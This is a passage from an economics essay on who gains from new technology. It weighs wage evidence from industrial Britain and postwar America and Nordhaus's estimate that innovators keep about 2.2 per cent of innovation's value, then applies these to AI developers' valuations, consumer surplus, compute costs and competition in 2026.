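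Allen's index seems the best of the three, since it relies more on prices that people actually paid. When Allen reran his model with Clark's figures, it still showed a pause in which wages lagged, though by less. The conclusion that workers were the main winners also depends on Clark's estimate that output per person grew by only 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, against an older estimate of 73 per cent. For Clark's estimate to be right, national income in 1801 must have been much higher than tax returns and contemporary writers indicate.

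The Humphries and Weisdorf series differs for another reason. Most historians estimate annual income by multiplying a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked. In *Unreal wages?* (2019), Humphries and Weisdorf instead used the pay of men on annual contracts. They concluded that the usual method overstates medieval incomes and understates those of the Industrial Revolution, when people worked more days. A labourer who goes from 250 days a year to 300 earns 20 per cent more at the same daily wage, so some of the extra income in this series is payment for lost leisure.

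No wage series captures everything that mattered to workers. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, adjusted his for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Averages also hide regional differences. Wages stagnated in the south of England but grew significantly in the north, where most of the new industry was, which makes it harder to blame the machines for the pause in wage growth.

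### War, food and population

Some historians blame the pause on events that had little to do with technology. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars drove up food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen leaves these out because his model reproduces the pause without them, but they may still have made it worse.

Population growth is a more serious rival explanation for stagnant real wages. Crafts and Mills (2020) estimate in *The Race between Population and Technology* that the English population could grow by 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 without pushing wages down, and that industrialisation raised this limit to 1.5 per cent. At the same time, earlier marriage and fewer deaths from epidemic disease raised population growth to unprecedented rates, peaking at about 1.5 per cent. Technology therefore increased the limit just enough to keep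 real wages from falling.

In their simulation without these population shocks, real wages grow by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with the actual 0.15 per cent. Over those sixty years, wages would have doubled instead of rising by 9 per cent. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the pause to population growth, and reject the common view that capital took most of the gains from new technology. Even in Allen's own model, wages rise by 46 per cent by 1840 if the population stays constant.

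Crafts and Mills warn that their model ignores any effect of population on invention, so the doubling is better read as a reference point than a forecast. But in three quite different models, population growth held wages down. Average wages would probably still have grown slowly before 1840 even if factory owners had been very generous. This does not excuse the handloom weavers' employers, whose workers lost more than half their real pay while the national average was roughly flat.

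### The United States since the 1940s

From the 1940s to the 1970s, large American companies controlled most new industrial technology, and ordinary workers gained almost at once. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, a review of the book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes three decades in which technology generated plenty of new tasks and labour's share of national income increased as unions organised. Of American children born in 1940, 90 per cent went on to earn more than their parents. (Their parents' incomes, at the end of the Depression, were an easy target.)

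This episode shows that narrow gains are avoidable, but it is less useful for finding out why. Seabright, reviewing the book in the TLS, points to an inconsistency: the book says that technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages, but also that labour did well in the 1950s and 1960s because the technologies of the time created as many opportunities as they displaced. Both can be true if workers needed new tasks and bargaining power together. But the United States had both in that period, so it cannot show whether either alone would have been enough.

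According to Loungani's summary of the book, real wages for most American workers have barely risen since about 1980. Only half of the children born in 1984 earned more than their parents. Acemoglu and Johnson add that real wages fell significantly for less educated workers. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019) finds that in both recent America and early industrial Britain, typical wages stagnated while technology advanced rapidly and profits soared. After Crafts's revisions, the term "Engels' pause" may suit America better than Britain, since labour's share of income did fall in America.

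If this is a pause, it has already lasted more than forty years for the workers at the bottom. It is unclear how much of it technology caused, because companies also moved production abroad during those decades. Acemoglu and Johnson see globalisation and automation as products of the same urge to cut labour costs. They may be right about the motive, but a shared motive makes the effects of each very hard to separate. The wage figures also leave out much of what people gained as users. Seabright notes that the internet gives anyone free access to a far larger library than the most privileged scholars had three decades earlier. So the gains from digital technology may have gone mainly to owners rather than workers, while also spreading very widely beyond its makers to its users.

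### Did technology cause the narrow gains?

A review in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that Acemoglu and Johnson blame technology and its owners for what governments did. The king's courts tied peasants to their lords and upheld the monasteries' local monopolies over mills, and slavery depended on the law. The builders of the Suez Canal, another of the book's examples, relied on forced labourers whom Egyptian soldiers rounded up and supervised.

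This is largely correct about those three cases, but Acemoglu and Johnson can accept it, because in their theory control of the state is one of the main forms of elite power. It does make the cases weaker evidence about machines, since medieval lords and American slaveholders took most of what their workers produced before they had mills or gins. Their history shows what happens to people who cannot leave, whatever the technology. Coercion explains less of the British case, where the law favoured employers without forcing anyone into a factory, and hardly any of the American experience since 1980.

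Like Noah Smith, the reviewer doubts that one can sort technologies into those that replace workers and those that create work. Even with textile machines, someone had to build and repair the looms, ship the cloth and sell it. Crafts gives this some support with figures for the lower middle class, which he takes as a sign of new kinds of work. It grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, so new tasks may have been more common before the railways than the book suggests. But few of these tasks probably went to handloom weavers, since 240,000 people stayed in that trade even though it paid so badly.

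Acemoglu and Johnson included a success story, post-war America, but they picked their episodes to illustrate an argument, and other choices would have given a different impression. Seabright offers the example of prehistoric spears and bows, which helped the weak against the strong more than clubs had, and so made power more equal without anyone regulating them. Vaccines would be another example. The choice of dates matters just as much. In Crafts's figures, output per worker grew 1.7 times as much as real earnings from 1770 to 1830, but less than 1.2 times as much from 1770 to 1860.

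The table compares the cases with the wage theory's six conditions for narrow gains. It lists spinning and power-loom weaving separately because they had opposite effects on weavers. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Replaces people, few new tasks | Workers cannot move | Small cost savings | Machines or inputs scarce or closely held | Employers need not compete; workers cannot organise | No check on those who choose the technology | Result for workers |
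|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills, 1100–1300 | Partly | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Little or no gain; population growth also lowered wages |
| Cotton gin, 1790s–1865 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No gain while slavery lasted |
| Spinning machines, 1770s–1800 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Boom in weavers' pay |
| Power loom, 1810s–1840s | Yes | Mostly | At first | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weavers' pay collapsed; factory pay flat |
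| United States, 1940s–1970s | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Wide gains within years |
| Digital technology since 1980 | Mostly | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Small gains for most, losses for the less educated |

These six cases are too few to show how often a new technology enriches only a few. Two of them also come from the same industry, and they were not chosen at random from the technologies of the past thousand years.

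The historical cases give some support to a conditional prediction. Workers fared worst where they could not move to comparable work and employers did not have to compete for them. Whether a machine replaced people predicts their outcomes less well, because the cotton gin increased the demand for labour but its workers gained nothing, while the spinning machines destroyed one trade and enriched another. The best comparison is between spinning and weaving, because the country, industry and political system were the same and the main difference was whether displaced workers had other work to move to. However, this rule was fitted to cases whose outcomes were already known, and with six conditions and only six cases, several other rules would fit about as well.

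## How much of an invention's value its makers keep

Early British cotton masters passed much of their savings on to the people who bought cloth. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, found the same pattern across the US nonfarm business sector. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the social value of innovation between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest reached buyers as lower prices. This is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that the makers of a new technology capture most of its gains.

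### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 per cent

Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the rents a firm earns from innovation, meaning the profits from an invention that exceed a normal return on investment and risk.

Nordhaus starts with a competitive industry in which every firm makes a product for $10 and sells it for $10. One firm then finds a way to make it for $8. The firm keeps a fraction α of the $2 saving, and buyers get the rest. Nordhaus calls α the appropriability ratio. If α is 7 per cent, the new price is $8.14.

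The firm's 14 cents shrink as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumes that the innovator's share erodes at a constant rate λ, so after θ years it keeps αe^(−λθ) of the saving. With λ at 20 per cent a year, an initial share α of 7 per cent falls to 2.6 per cent after five years and to less than 1 per cent after ten.

He could not observe α directly, so he looked at whether profits rose when productivity did. In an industry with steady productivity growth of h a year, his model implies:

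Schumpeterian profit as a share of costs = αh ÷ (λ − h)

If innovators keep a large share of the value they create, faster productivity growth should noticeably raise capital owners' income relative to costs. In the American data, the increase was small. Eight versions of the calculation, some using yearly figures and others ten-year averages, give values between 5.9 and 10.4 per cent for α, the share innovators keep. Nordhaus takes 7 per cent as his central value.

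The last step turns a first-year share into a lifetime share. Take an invention that saves the economy $100 million in its first year. Nordhaus lets the saving grow with the economy at g = 3 per cent a year and discounts future money at r = 10 per cent a year. All the savings, now and later, are then worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or $1,429 million today. The innovator starts with $7 million a year, which erodes by a further 20 per cent a year, so its profits are worth $7 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), or $26 million. In general:

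lifetime share = α × (r − g) ÷ (r − g + λ)

These numbers give 1.8 per cent. Nordhaus does not write the formula out, and he may have used the average of his eight estimates of α, 8.3 per cent, which does give 2.2 per cent. His results range from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent.

Erosion matters more here than the initial share. The innovator in the example would keep 7 per cent permanently if the share did not erode, but with erosion, even an innovator who kept the whole saving at first would end up with only 26 per cent of the lifetime value.

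### What the estimate cannot show

Nordhaus assumes the 20 per cent erosion rate and supports it with data on how long firms renew their patents. When he tried to estimate erosion and appropriability together, he got negative erosion rates, which make no sense. He attributes them to the business cycle, because productivity and profits both rise in a boom even without new inventions. The same problem could inflate his estimates of α. But the ten-year averages, which should smooth out most of the cycle, give slightly higher values than the yearly data, so any such error is probably not large.

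Measured productivity is also an imperfect guide to what innovation is worth. Price statistics can miss the benefits of new products. American productivity rises when firms adopt foreign inventions, but the profits from those inventions go abroad. American inventors also earn money overseas that isn't reflected in American productivity. Nordhaus cannot tell whether this makes his result too high or too low.

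Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 per cent of the benefit from innovation counts only profit above a normal return on their research spending. Readers often overlook this. The Cafe Hayek blog post *What a Bargain!* (2004) concludes that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit, but society also pays innovators the normal return. For a technology that needs as much capital as frontier AI, normal returns could be a very large income even if no developer ever earned more than that.

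A few inventors can also make great fortunes when the average share is low. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), NBER's summary of the paper, contrasts drug companies, whose strong patents may let them keep much of the value of a new medicine, with weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can keep much. If there were 100 inventions worth $10 billion each, and five inventors kept 40 per cent of the value of theirs while the other 95 shared $2 billion, those five would make $4 billion each and the average share would still be 2.2 per cent.

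The estimate does not measure how the other 97.8 per cent is divided among consumers, who include rich and poor households and people who lost their jobs to the invention.

This is why Nordhaus's account and Acemoglu and Johnson's can both be right. Suppose a firm spends $60 on wages and $40 on capital for each unit it makes. A new machine replaces $30 of wages and costs $28, just enough to give the machine's makers and owners a normal return. Competition then cuts the price by the $2 saved. Buyers receive the entire gain, and the machine's makers keep none of it as Schumpeterian profit. Yet labour's share of the firm's costs falls from 60 per cent to 31 per cent. If the displaced workers find no comparable work, they lose far more than $2 per unit.

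Nordhaus's method would not detect that shift. He measures how much profits change with productivity, and a so-so technology moves a lot of income from workers to capital while barely raising productivity. The period he studied also includes both the decades when American workers did well and the two decades after 1980, when, as Loungani reports, most real wages hardly grew. A low share for innovators was evidently compatible with either outcome for workers.

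His result rules out one version of the elite-capture story, in which inventors as a group keep most of the value of their inventions, but it is consistent with the claim that owners gain at workers' expense.

### The alchemist fallacy

Someone who learned to turn lead into gold might expect to become immensely rich. The alchemist fallacy, as Harford (2015), in *It’s tough turning ideas into gold*, explains it, is to believe that gold would stay precious once the method was simple. His example is glass, which was once rare enough for Tutankhamun's jewellery. Venice kept its glassmakers on the island of Murano and forbade them to leave the state on pain of death, but some left anyway and set up elsewhere. Glass is now so cheap that people throw it away after drinking the water inside. (Harford puts the innovators' share at 3.7 per cent, where the 2004 paper has 2.2; either figure makes the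 same point.)

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus blames this mistake for the bubble in technology shares in the late 1990s. His 2004 paper imagines that computers, software and communications make up 5 per cent of a $10 trillion economy, and that their productivity growth suddenly rises to 15 per cent a year. If the firms could keep 90 per cent of the benefit for a long time, their value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7 per cent, it would rise by $410 billion. (A footnote gives the higher share as half instead of 90 per cent, so the comparison is only rough.) Nordhaus thought even half was wildly implausible, because new firms could enter easily and information costs very little to copy. Two decades earlier, a rival to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have needed a large staff of scholars and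 editors, but by 2004 people could read encyclopaedias online for free.

Investors in AI may be repeating the mistake. OpenAI was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when it filed to go public (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Suppose that $3 trillion of the combined total reflects expected Schumpeterian profits. If the two firms keep 2.2 per cent of the value they create, that value must have a present value of $136 trillion. At Nordhaus's growth and discount rates, they would have to create about $9.5 trillion in the first year, roughly a third of the size of the US economy in 2024. If they keep 25 per cent, they would have to create $840 billion in the first year.

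So the valuations make sense only if AI is worth an extraordinary amount, or if its developers keep far more of its value than most innovators have. Either could be true. The first-year figures would also be lower if the value grew much faster than 3 per cent a year, as investors surely expect.

### What users gain from AI

The early evidence on AI resembles Nordhaus's pattern. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans received about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. The surplus was about 0.33 per cent of US GDP, according to the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025).

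The calculation multiplies 82.3 million users by an average value of $98 a month and by twelve months. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the survey that produced the average. The researchers ask each user whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting tomorrow, in return for a sum of money. A computer picks the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve, up to $500, is the average value. Anyone who gave up AI would also stop paying for it, so the answers measure what users gain beyond the price.

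The estimates have since grown:

| | Average value per user, per month | Median value | Users | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the annual figure had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

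The average is far higher than the median. Three users who would accept $2, $11 and $360 have an average of $124, and nearly all of it comes from the third user. The average is still the right number for calculating a total, which has to include such users, but it depends heavily on a few people's answers to a hypothetical question. It could be too high or too low. About 12 per cent of users turned down even $500, and the calculation ignores anything they would want above that. An earlier paper, *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), compared the method with experiments in which people actually had to give up Facebook. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of lecture slides by Collis, puts the values from Facebook experiments with real consequences at 3.5 times the hypothetical ones.

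The sources for the $97 billion estimate also disagree about dates. Collis's slides place the $98 survey at the end of 2024, but the 2026 paper places it in July 2025 and mentions a smaller survey from December 2024 with a median of only $0.52. If the paper is right, the estimate for 2024 combines the number of users in 2024 with a valuation from 2025, and is probably too high.

The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, thinks the later $172 billion is also far too high and suggests about $25 billion. His best argument is that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, about seven times as much on average across many goods. He also points out that only about one in eighteen ChatGPT users pays for it, when the cheapest plan he counts costs $20 a month. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a user who declines to pay still has the free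 version, so the refusal shows only that the upgrade is worth less than $20 a month to them. His deduction for substitutes such as Google Search is doubtful too, because people in the survey knew they would keep the rest of the internet.

Data on what people do, rather than the value they say they get, also suggest large gains for users. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the existing habits of its users, they predicted which households would adopt it from their browsing before its release. Adopters spent no more time on productive tasks such as job searches and research, but much more on leisure. Using a model of how households divide their time, the researchers infer that ChatGPT made the productive tasks 76 to 176 per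 cent more efficient. They did not observe phone use or offline activity, and they put no dollar value on the gains. Richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster, and the gap widened over time, so users, like Nordhaus's consumers, are not a uniform group.

### What share would be historically unusual

According to Collis's slides, consumers received about 93 per cent of the gains from generative AI in 2024, compared with 97 per cent for twentieth-century technology. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares consumer surplus with the companies' revenue, before the cost of chips and staff, while the second, from Nordhaus, counts only profit above a normal return, known as Schumpeterian profit. AI developers' Schumpeterian profit in 2024 was probably negative.

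For a fairer test, take the top of Nordhaus's range, 3.3 per cent of lifetime value, as the limit of what is historically normal. How much a developer must keep at the start to exceed it depends on how quickly its advantage erodes:

| Erosion rate per year | Lifetime share if the developer starts with 7% | Starting share needed to keep 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 6% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 27% |
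| 100% | 0.5% | 50% |

At Nordhaus's erosion rate, then, developers' returns would be unusual if developers initially kept more than about 13 per cent of the value they create. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from the main AI tools at $14.2 billion in 2025, and the US consumer surplus at $116 billion. Even if all the revenue had come from Americans and all of it had been profit, it would have been 11 per cent of the total value to developers and US consumers. On stevenc81's much lower estimate of the surplus that year, about $20 billion, a Schumpeterian profit of $3 billion would exceed 13 per cent of the total.

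Much of the developers' revenue now comes from businesses, whose gains these surveys do not measure. Counting that revenue without those gains, as stevenc81 does, makes the developers' share look too large. Tully reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, which allows a rough bound on its share. Counting all of that income as Schumpeterian profit is generous, because it does not deduct staff share awards or any normal return to investors. Even so, Anthropic's share would exceed 13 per cent only if its customers gained less than about $11 billion beyond what they paid, or 68 cents for every dollar they spent.

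A historically normal share could still make developers very rich. If AI came to be worth $5 trillion a year, 2.2 per cent of that would be $110 billion. To keep an unusually large share, developers would have to protect their profits from rivals for longer than most earlier innovators did.

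## Compute, competition and the profits of AI developers

Most innovators in Nordhaus's data kept little of the value they created, because rivals copied or overtook them. AI developers might keep more, since very few firms can afford to copy them. But they might keep less, since those firms sell much the same thing and customers can switch between them in minutes.

### What a frontier model costs

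*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of an AI model into three parts. Training the general model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays before it has any customers. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as giving health advice, is a smaller fixed cost. Running the model for customers, called inference, is a variable cost that is low for each query. Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a syllable.

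Training a model costs the same whether it has one customer or a hundred million, so the average cost per customer falls as the developer gains customers. One model can also check code, edit text and plan holidays, so the developer does not have to train a new one for each market.

The compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. Such estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trials before it. By then, spending on compute for frontier systems had tripled every year for about 15 years. Korinek and Vipra point out that if the trend continued, a single model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

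A company needs more than money to start developing frontier AI. In early 2024, Nvidia, an American chip designer, had an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main chips for AI. Experienced researchers are also scarce, because the work takes years to learn. They prefer employers that already have plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

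### The case for concentration

These costs limit how many developers a market can support. Suppose that each developer must spend $10 billion a year on training, and that customers pay the whole industry $50 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. At most five developers can break even. If the cost of training triples while the industry's income above running costs doubles, at most three can. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or this income will rise faster.

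They also worry that the market could "tip", as the markets for many digital platforms did in the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly rents. Platforms had strong network effects, meaning that each user made the service more valuable to the others. AI models mostly lack these, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a stranger joins. But users of both platforms and AI models tend to stay with the product they know, and their data can improve it.

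AI developers may have another route to monopoly that platforms did not have. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and do research, and so finish its next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop. It was mostly a prospect in 2024, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public that the company's core plan is now to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In a later version of the application, Anthropic added that its models may soon make AI progress twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024.

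Faster progress concentrates the market only if rivals do not speed up too. A developer six months behind the leader would be three months behind if both doubled their pace.

Korinek and Vipra are also concerned about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google, for example, designs its own chips, trains its own models and puts them into its own email and office software. A cloud company that also develops models could refuse to rent chips to competing developers, or overcharge them. But integration can also lower prices, because separate firms each add their own markup.

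Anthropic faces this danger because by October 2026 it had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which also develop AI models. But four suppliers protect it better than one would. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI has since also signed contracts with Google and Amazon.

The strongest evidence against concentration comes from Korinek and Vipra themselves. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. A year later, 14 companies had made models that outscored the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. People comparing answers from the top model and the fifth-ranked one would be expected to prefer the top model's only 57 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of its output by 92 per cent in less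 than 18 months, and Meta was giving its models away.

However, entering the market is easier than staying competitive. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent one of its two main data centres, and part of the other, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

### Recovering the cost of training

Suppose that training a model costs $6 billion, that running it costs $1 per million tokens, and that the model is out of date after a year. Customers will buy 10 billion lots of a million tokens at any price up to $3 a lot. If two developers have equally good models and charge the same price, they split the market:

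| | Price per million tokens | Income above running costs, per developer | Profit after training, per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $3 | $20 billion | +$14 billion |
| Two developers, no price war | $3 | $10 billion | +$4 billion |
| Two developers, some price cuts | $2 | $5 billion | −$1 billion |
| Two developers, full price war | $1 | $0 | −$6 billion |

Two developers would both profit at $3, but each has a reason to cut its price. A developer that charged $2.90 would win every customer and earn $19 billion above running costs instead of $10 billion. Its rival would then charge $2.80, and so on. Neither can recover its $6 billion by holding out for a higher price, so each would rather sell at anything above $1 than lose its customers. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to it.

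The result depends on each developer being able to serve the whole market, so a shortage of chips can protect developers from a price war. If each had only enough chips for 4 billion lots, the two together could not meet demand, and neither would gain by undercutting the other. The price would stay at $3, and each would make $2 billion after paying for training.

Open-weight models can reduce a frontier developer's profits even when it has no direct rival. Suppose an open-weight model costs $1.20 to use and customers will pay at most 50 cents more for the frontier model. The frontier developer can then charge no more than $1.70. At that price, it would make $1 billion after paying for training if it had the whole market to itself, but would lose $2.5 billion if it had an equal rival.

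### Where the money went in 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1* (2026), the application that Mowshowitz read, and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has given figures only to investors, and the press has reported them.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
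| Anthropic, April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Anthropic, July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI, April–June | about $6.7 billion | not public | −$10.1 billion |
| OpenAI, July–September | $10.0 billion | not public | −$10.9 billion |

Anthropic earned 67 cents of revenue for each dollar spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the third-quarter loss to extra computing capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes about $2 billion of the quarter's costs to a donation-matching scheme. Without that scheme, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

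A developer can earn a lot on each sale and still make almost no profit because of what it spends on training and research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Its total compute and infrastructure costs were about $8.9 billion, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of the difference was spent on developing future models.

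OpenAI's figures leave out the shares it gives to staff, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion for the third quarter. With those included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, compared with 3 cents for Anthropic. The two developers have similar products, but OpenAI has concentrated more on consumers, most of whom pay nothing for ChatGPT, and this is one likely reason for the difference. Businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, however.

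For every $100 of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic spent $58 on compute and infrastructure and $45 on everything else, a loss of $3. As an illustration, suppose that a cloud company received the $58, spent $10 of it on electricity and staff, kept $8, and spent $40 on its data centres. Chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully, so $32 would go on equipment. If all of it came from Nvidia, which aims for a gross margin of around 75 per cent, Nvidia would pay its own suppliers $8 and have $24 left, before research and staff costs. Anthropic also uses chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, and on those the two cloud companies would keep much of the $24 that would otherwise go to Nvidia.

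Nvidia's suppliers have done well too. Memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and AI chips are likely to take 60 per cent of one of its most important production lines in 2026, up from 9 per cent in 2025.

The cloud companies earn rent from the data centres, but they are taking a large risk. Analysts expected the four biggest to invest $665 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that investment now takes up most of their operating profits. If demand falls short, they may own chips that nobody wants to rent at today's prices.

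At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year. That is less than the $172 billion consumer surplus of American users alone, and the surplus figure excludes the gains of businesses that build applications on the models.

### Who has the compute

Chip supply is far more concentrated than chip use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent. Including the frontier teams at Google and Meta, the total was probably still less than half.

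The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems that choose which advertisements and videos to show users. These estimates are rough because companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but use much of it for other purposes or, in Google's case, rent it out.

The leaders' share of compute is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two developers with a combined 20 per cent share kept quadrupling their compute while the world's total kept tripling, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. There would then be little left to buy from other users, so for the two to keep quadrupling their compute, world spending on AI chips and data centres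 would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Nobody can therefore project the leaders' growth very far into the future. But compute could become concentrated within a few years even if open-weight models stay close to the frontier, because people who download a model still need chips to run it.

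### Railways, power stations and airlines

AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide in 2026, which Epoch AI equates to almost 1 per cent of world output or 3 per cent of US GDP, although not all of the money is spent in the United States. Earlier networks also cost enormous sums before they earned anything. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur look at railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines, and find that the firms that built the capacity rarely kept much of the value.

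Direct and indirect returns on American railway capital came to an estimated 15 per cent a year up to 1860, but once capacity had caught up with demand, competition cut profits and many railways went bankrupt. Telecoms companies went through the same cycle much faster. Their capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the end of the 1990s, prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically have net margins of only 2 to 4 per cent.

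The number of firms is a poor guide to how much they compete. There were many railway companies, but each often had a region to itself. Narayanan and Kapur count at least three developers at the AI frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). That is very few, but a business anywhere can in principle buy from all of them. A railway could also earn money from the same track for decades, whereas the top five AI models that Korinek and Vipra listed in September 2024 were all less than three months old.

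Two of the six industries escaped thin margins, TSMC by becoming almost the only manufacturer of leading-edge chips, and cloud companies by making it expensive for customers to leave. They charged fees for moving data out and gave discounts to customers who promised to spend a certain amount.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, argues that regulation, more than competition, kept railways, electricity companies and telephone companies from taking the value they created. This matters for the theory in *Power and Progress* because, if he is right, voters and governments did much to spread the gains. AI developers could then keep more than railways did wherever governments are weaker or slower to act.

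### Are developers already keeping the profit?

*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the best case that AI developers are starting to earn a larger share of the money from AI. It reports that chip, power and memory companies made most of that money between 2023 and 2025. In December 2025, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, became good enough for serious office work, and businesses then began to pay far more for AI. The paper estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in the first months of 2026.

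This happened even though Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025. Nvidia's newer systems produce about 17 times as many tokens per chip as its older ones for about 70 per cent more money, which lowers the cost of a token by 90 per cent. Customers also moved from cheaper models to more expensive ones.

Nishball and colleagues give two reasons why competition will not eliminate these margins. First, open-weight models are still noticeably worse at real work, so they do little to hold down the price of the best models. Second, no developer has enough chips to serve everyone, so none needs to undercut the others, as in the earlier example with limited capacity.

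Their claim that developers now capture "all the value" can only be true of the value that goes to suppliers. They also say that tasks that once took thousands of dollars' worth of labour now take a few dollars' worth of tokens, so users must be keeping nearly all of the benefit. Gross margin also excludes the cost of training the next model.

Another weakness in the argument is that a chip shortage lets developers charge more but also lets chip owners charge developers more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, over half its total compute bill. Nishball and colleagues accept that Nvidia and TSMC could raise their prices a lot, and think the two companies have made a mistake by not doing so. If they do, they will take part of the developers' margin.

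### Squeezed from both sides

The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect competition to pass most of the value to users. Their paper, *Three theses on AI value capture*, describes developers as buying from suppliers that are close to monopolies and selling to customers who can leave at once. A business can send its requests to a different developer's model by changing a setting. If frontier developers all raised their prices, many customers would turn to open-weight models.

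On this view, a developer may make a profit but has to spend it on the next model or fall behind. EMI, a British company, invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979. But by 1980 EMI needed rescuing, because it had spent all the income from the scanner on staying ahead.

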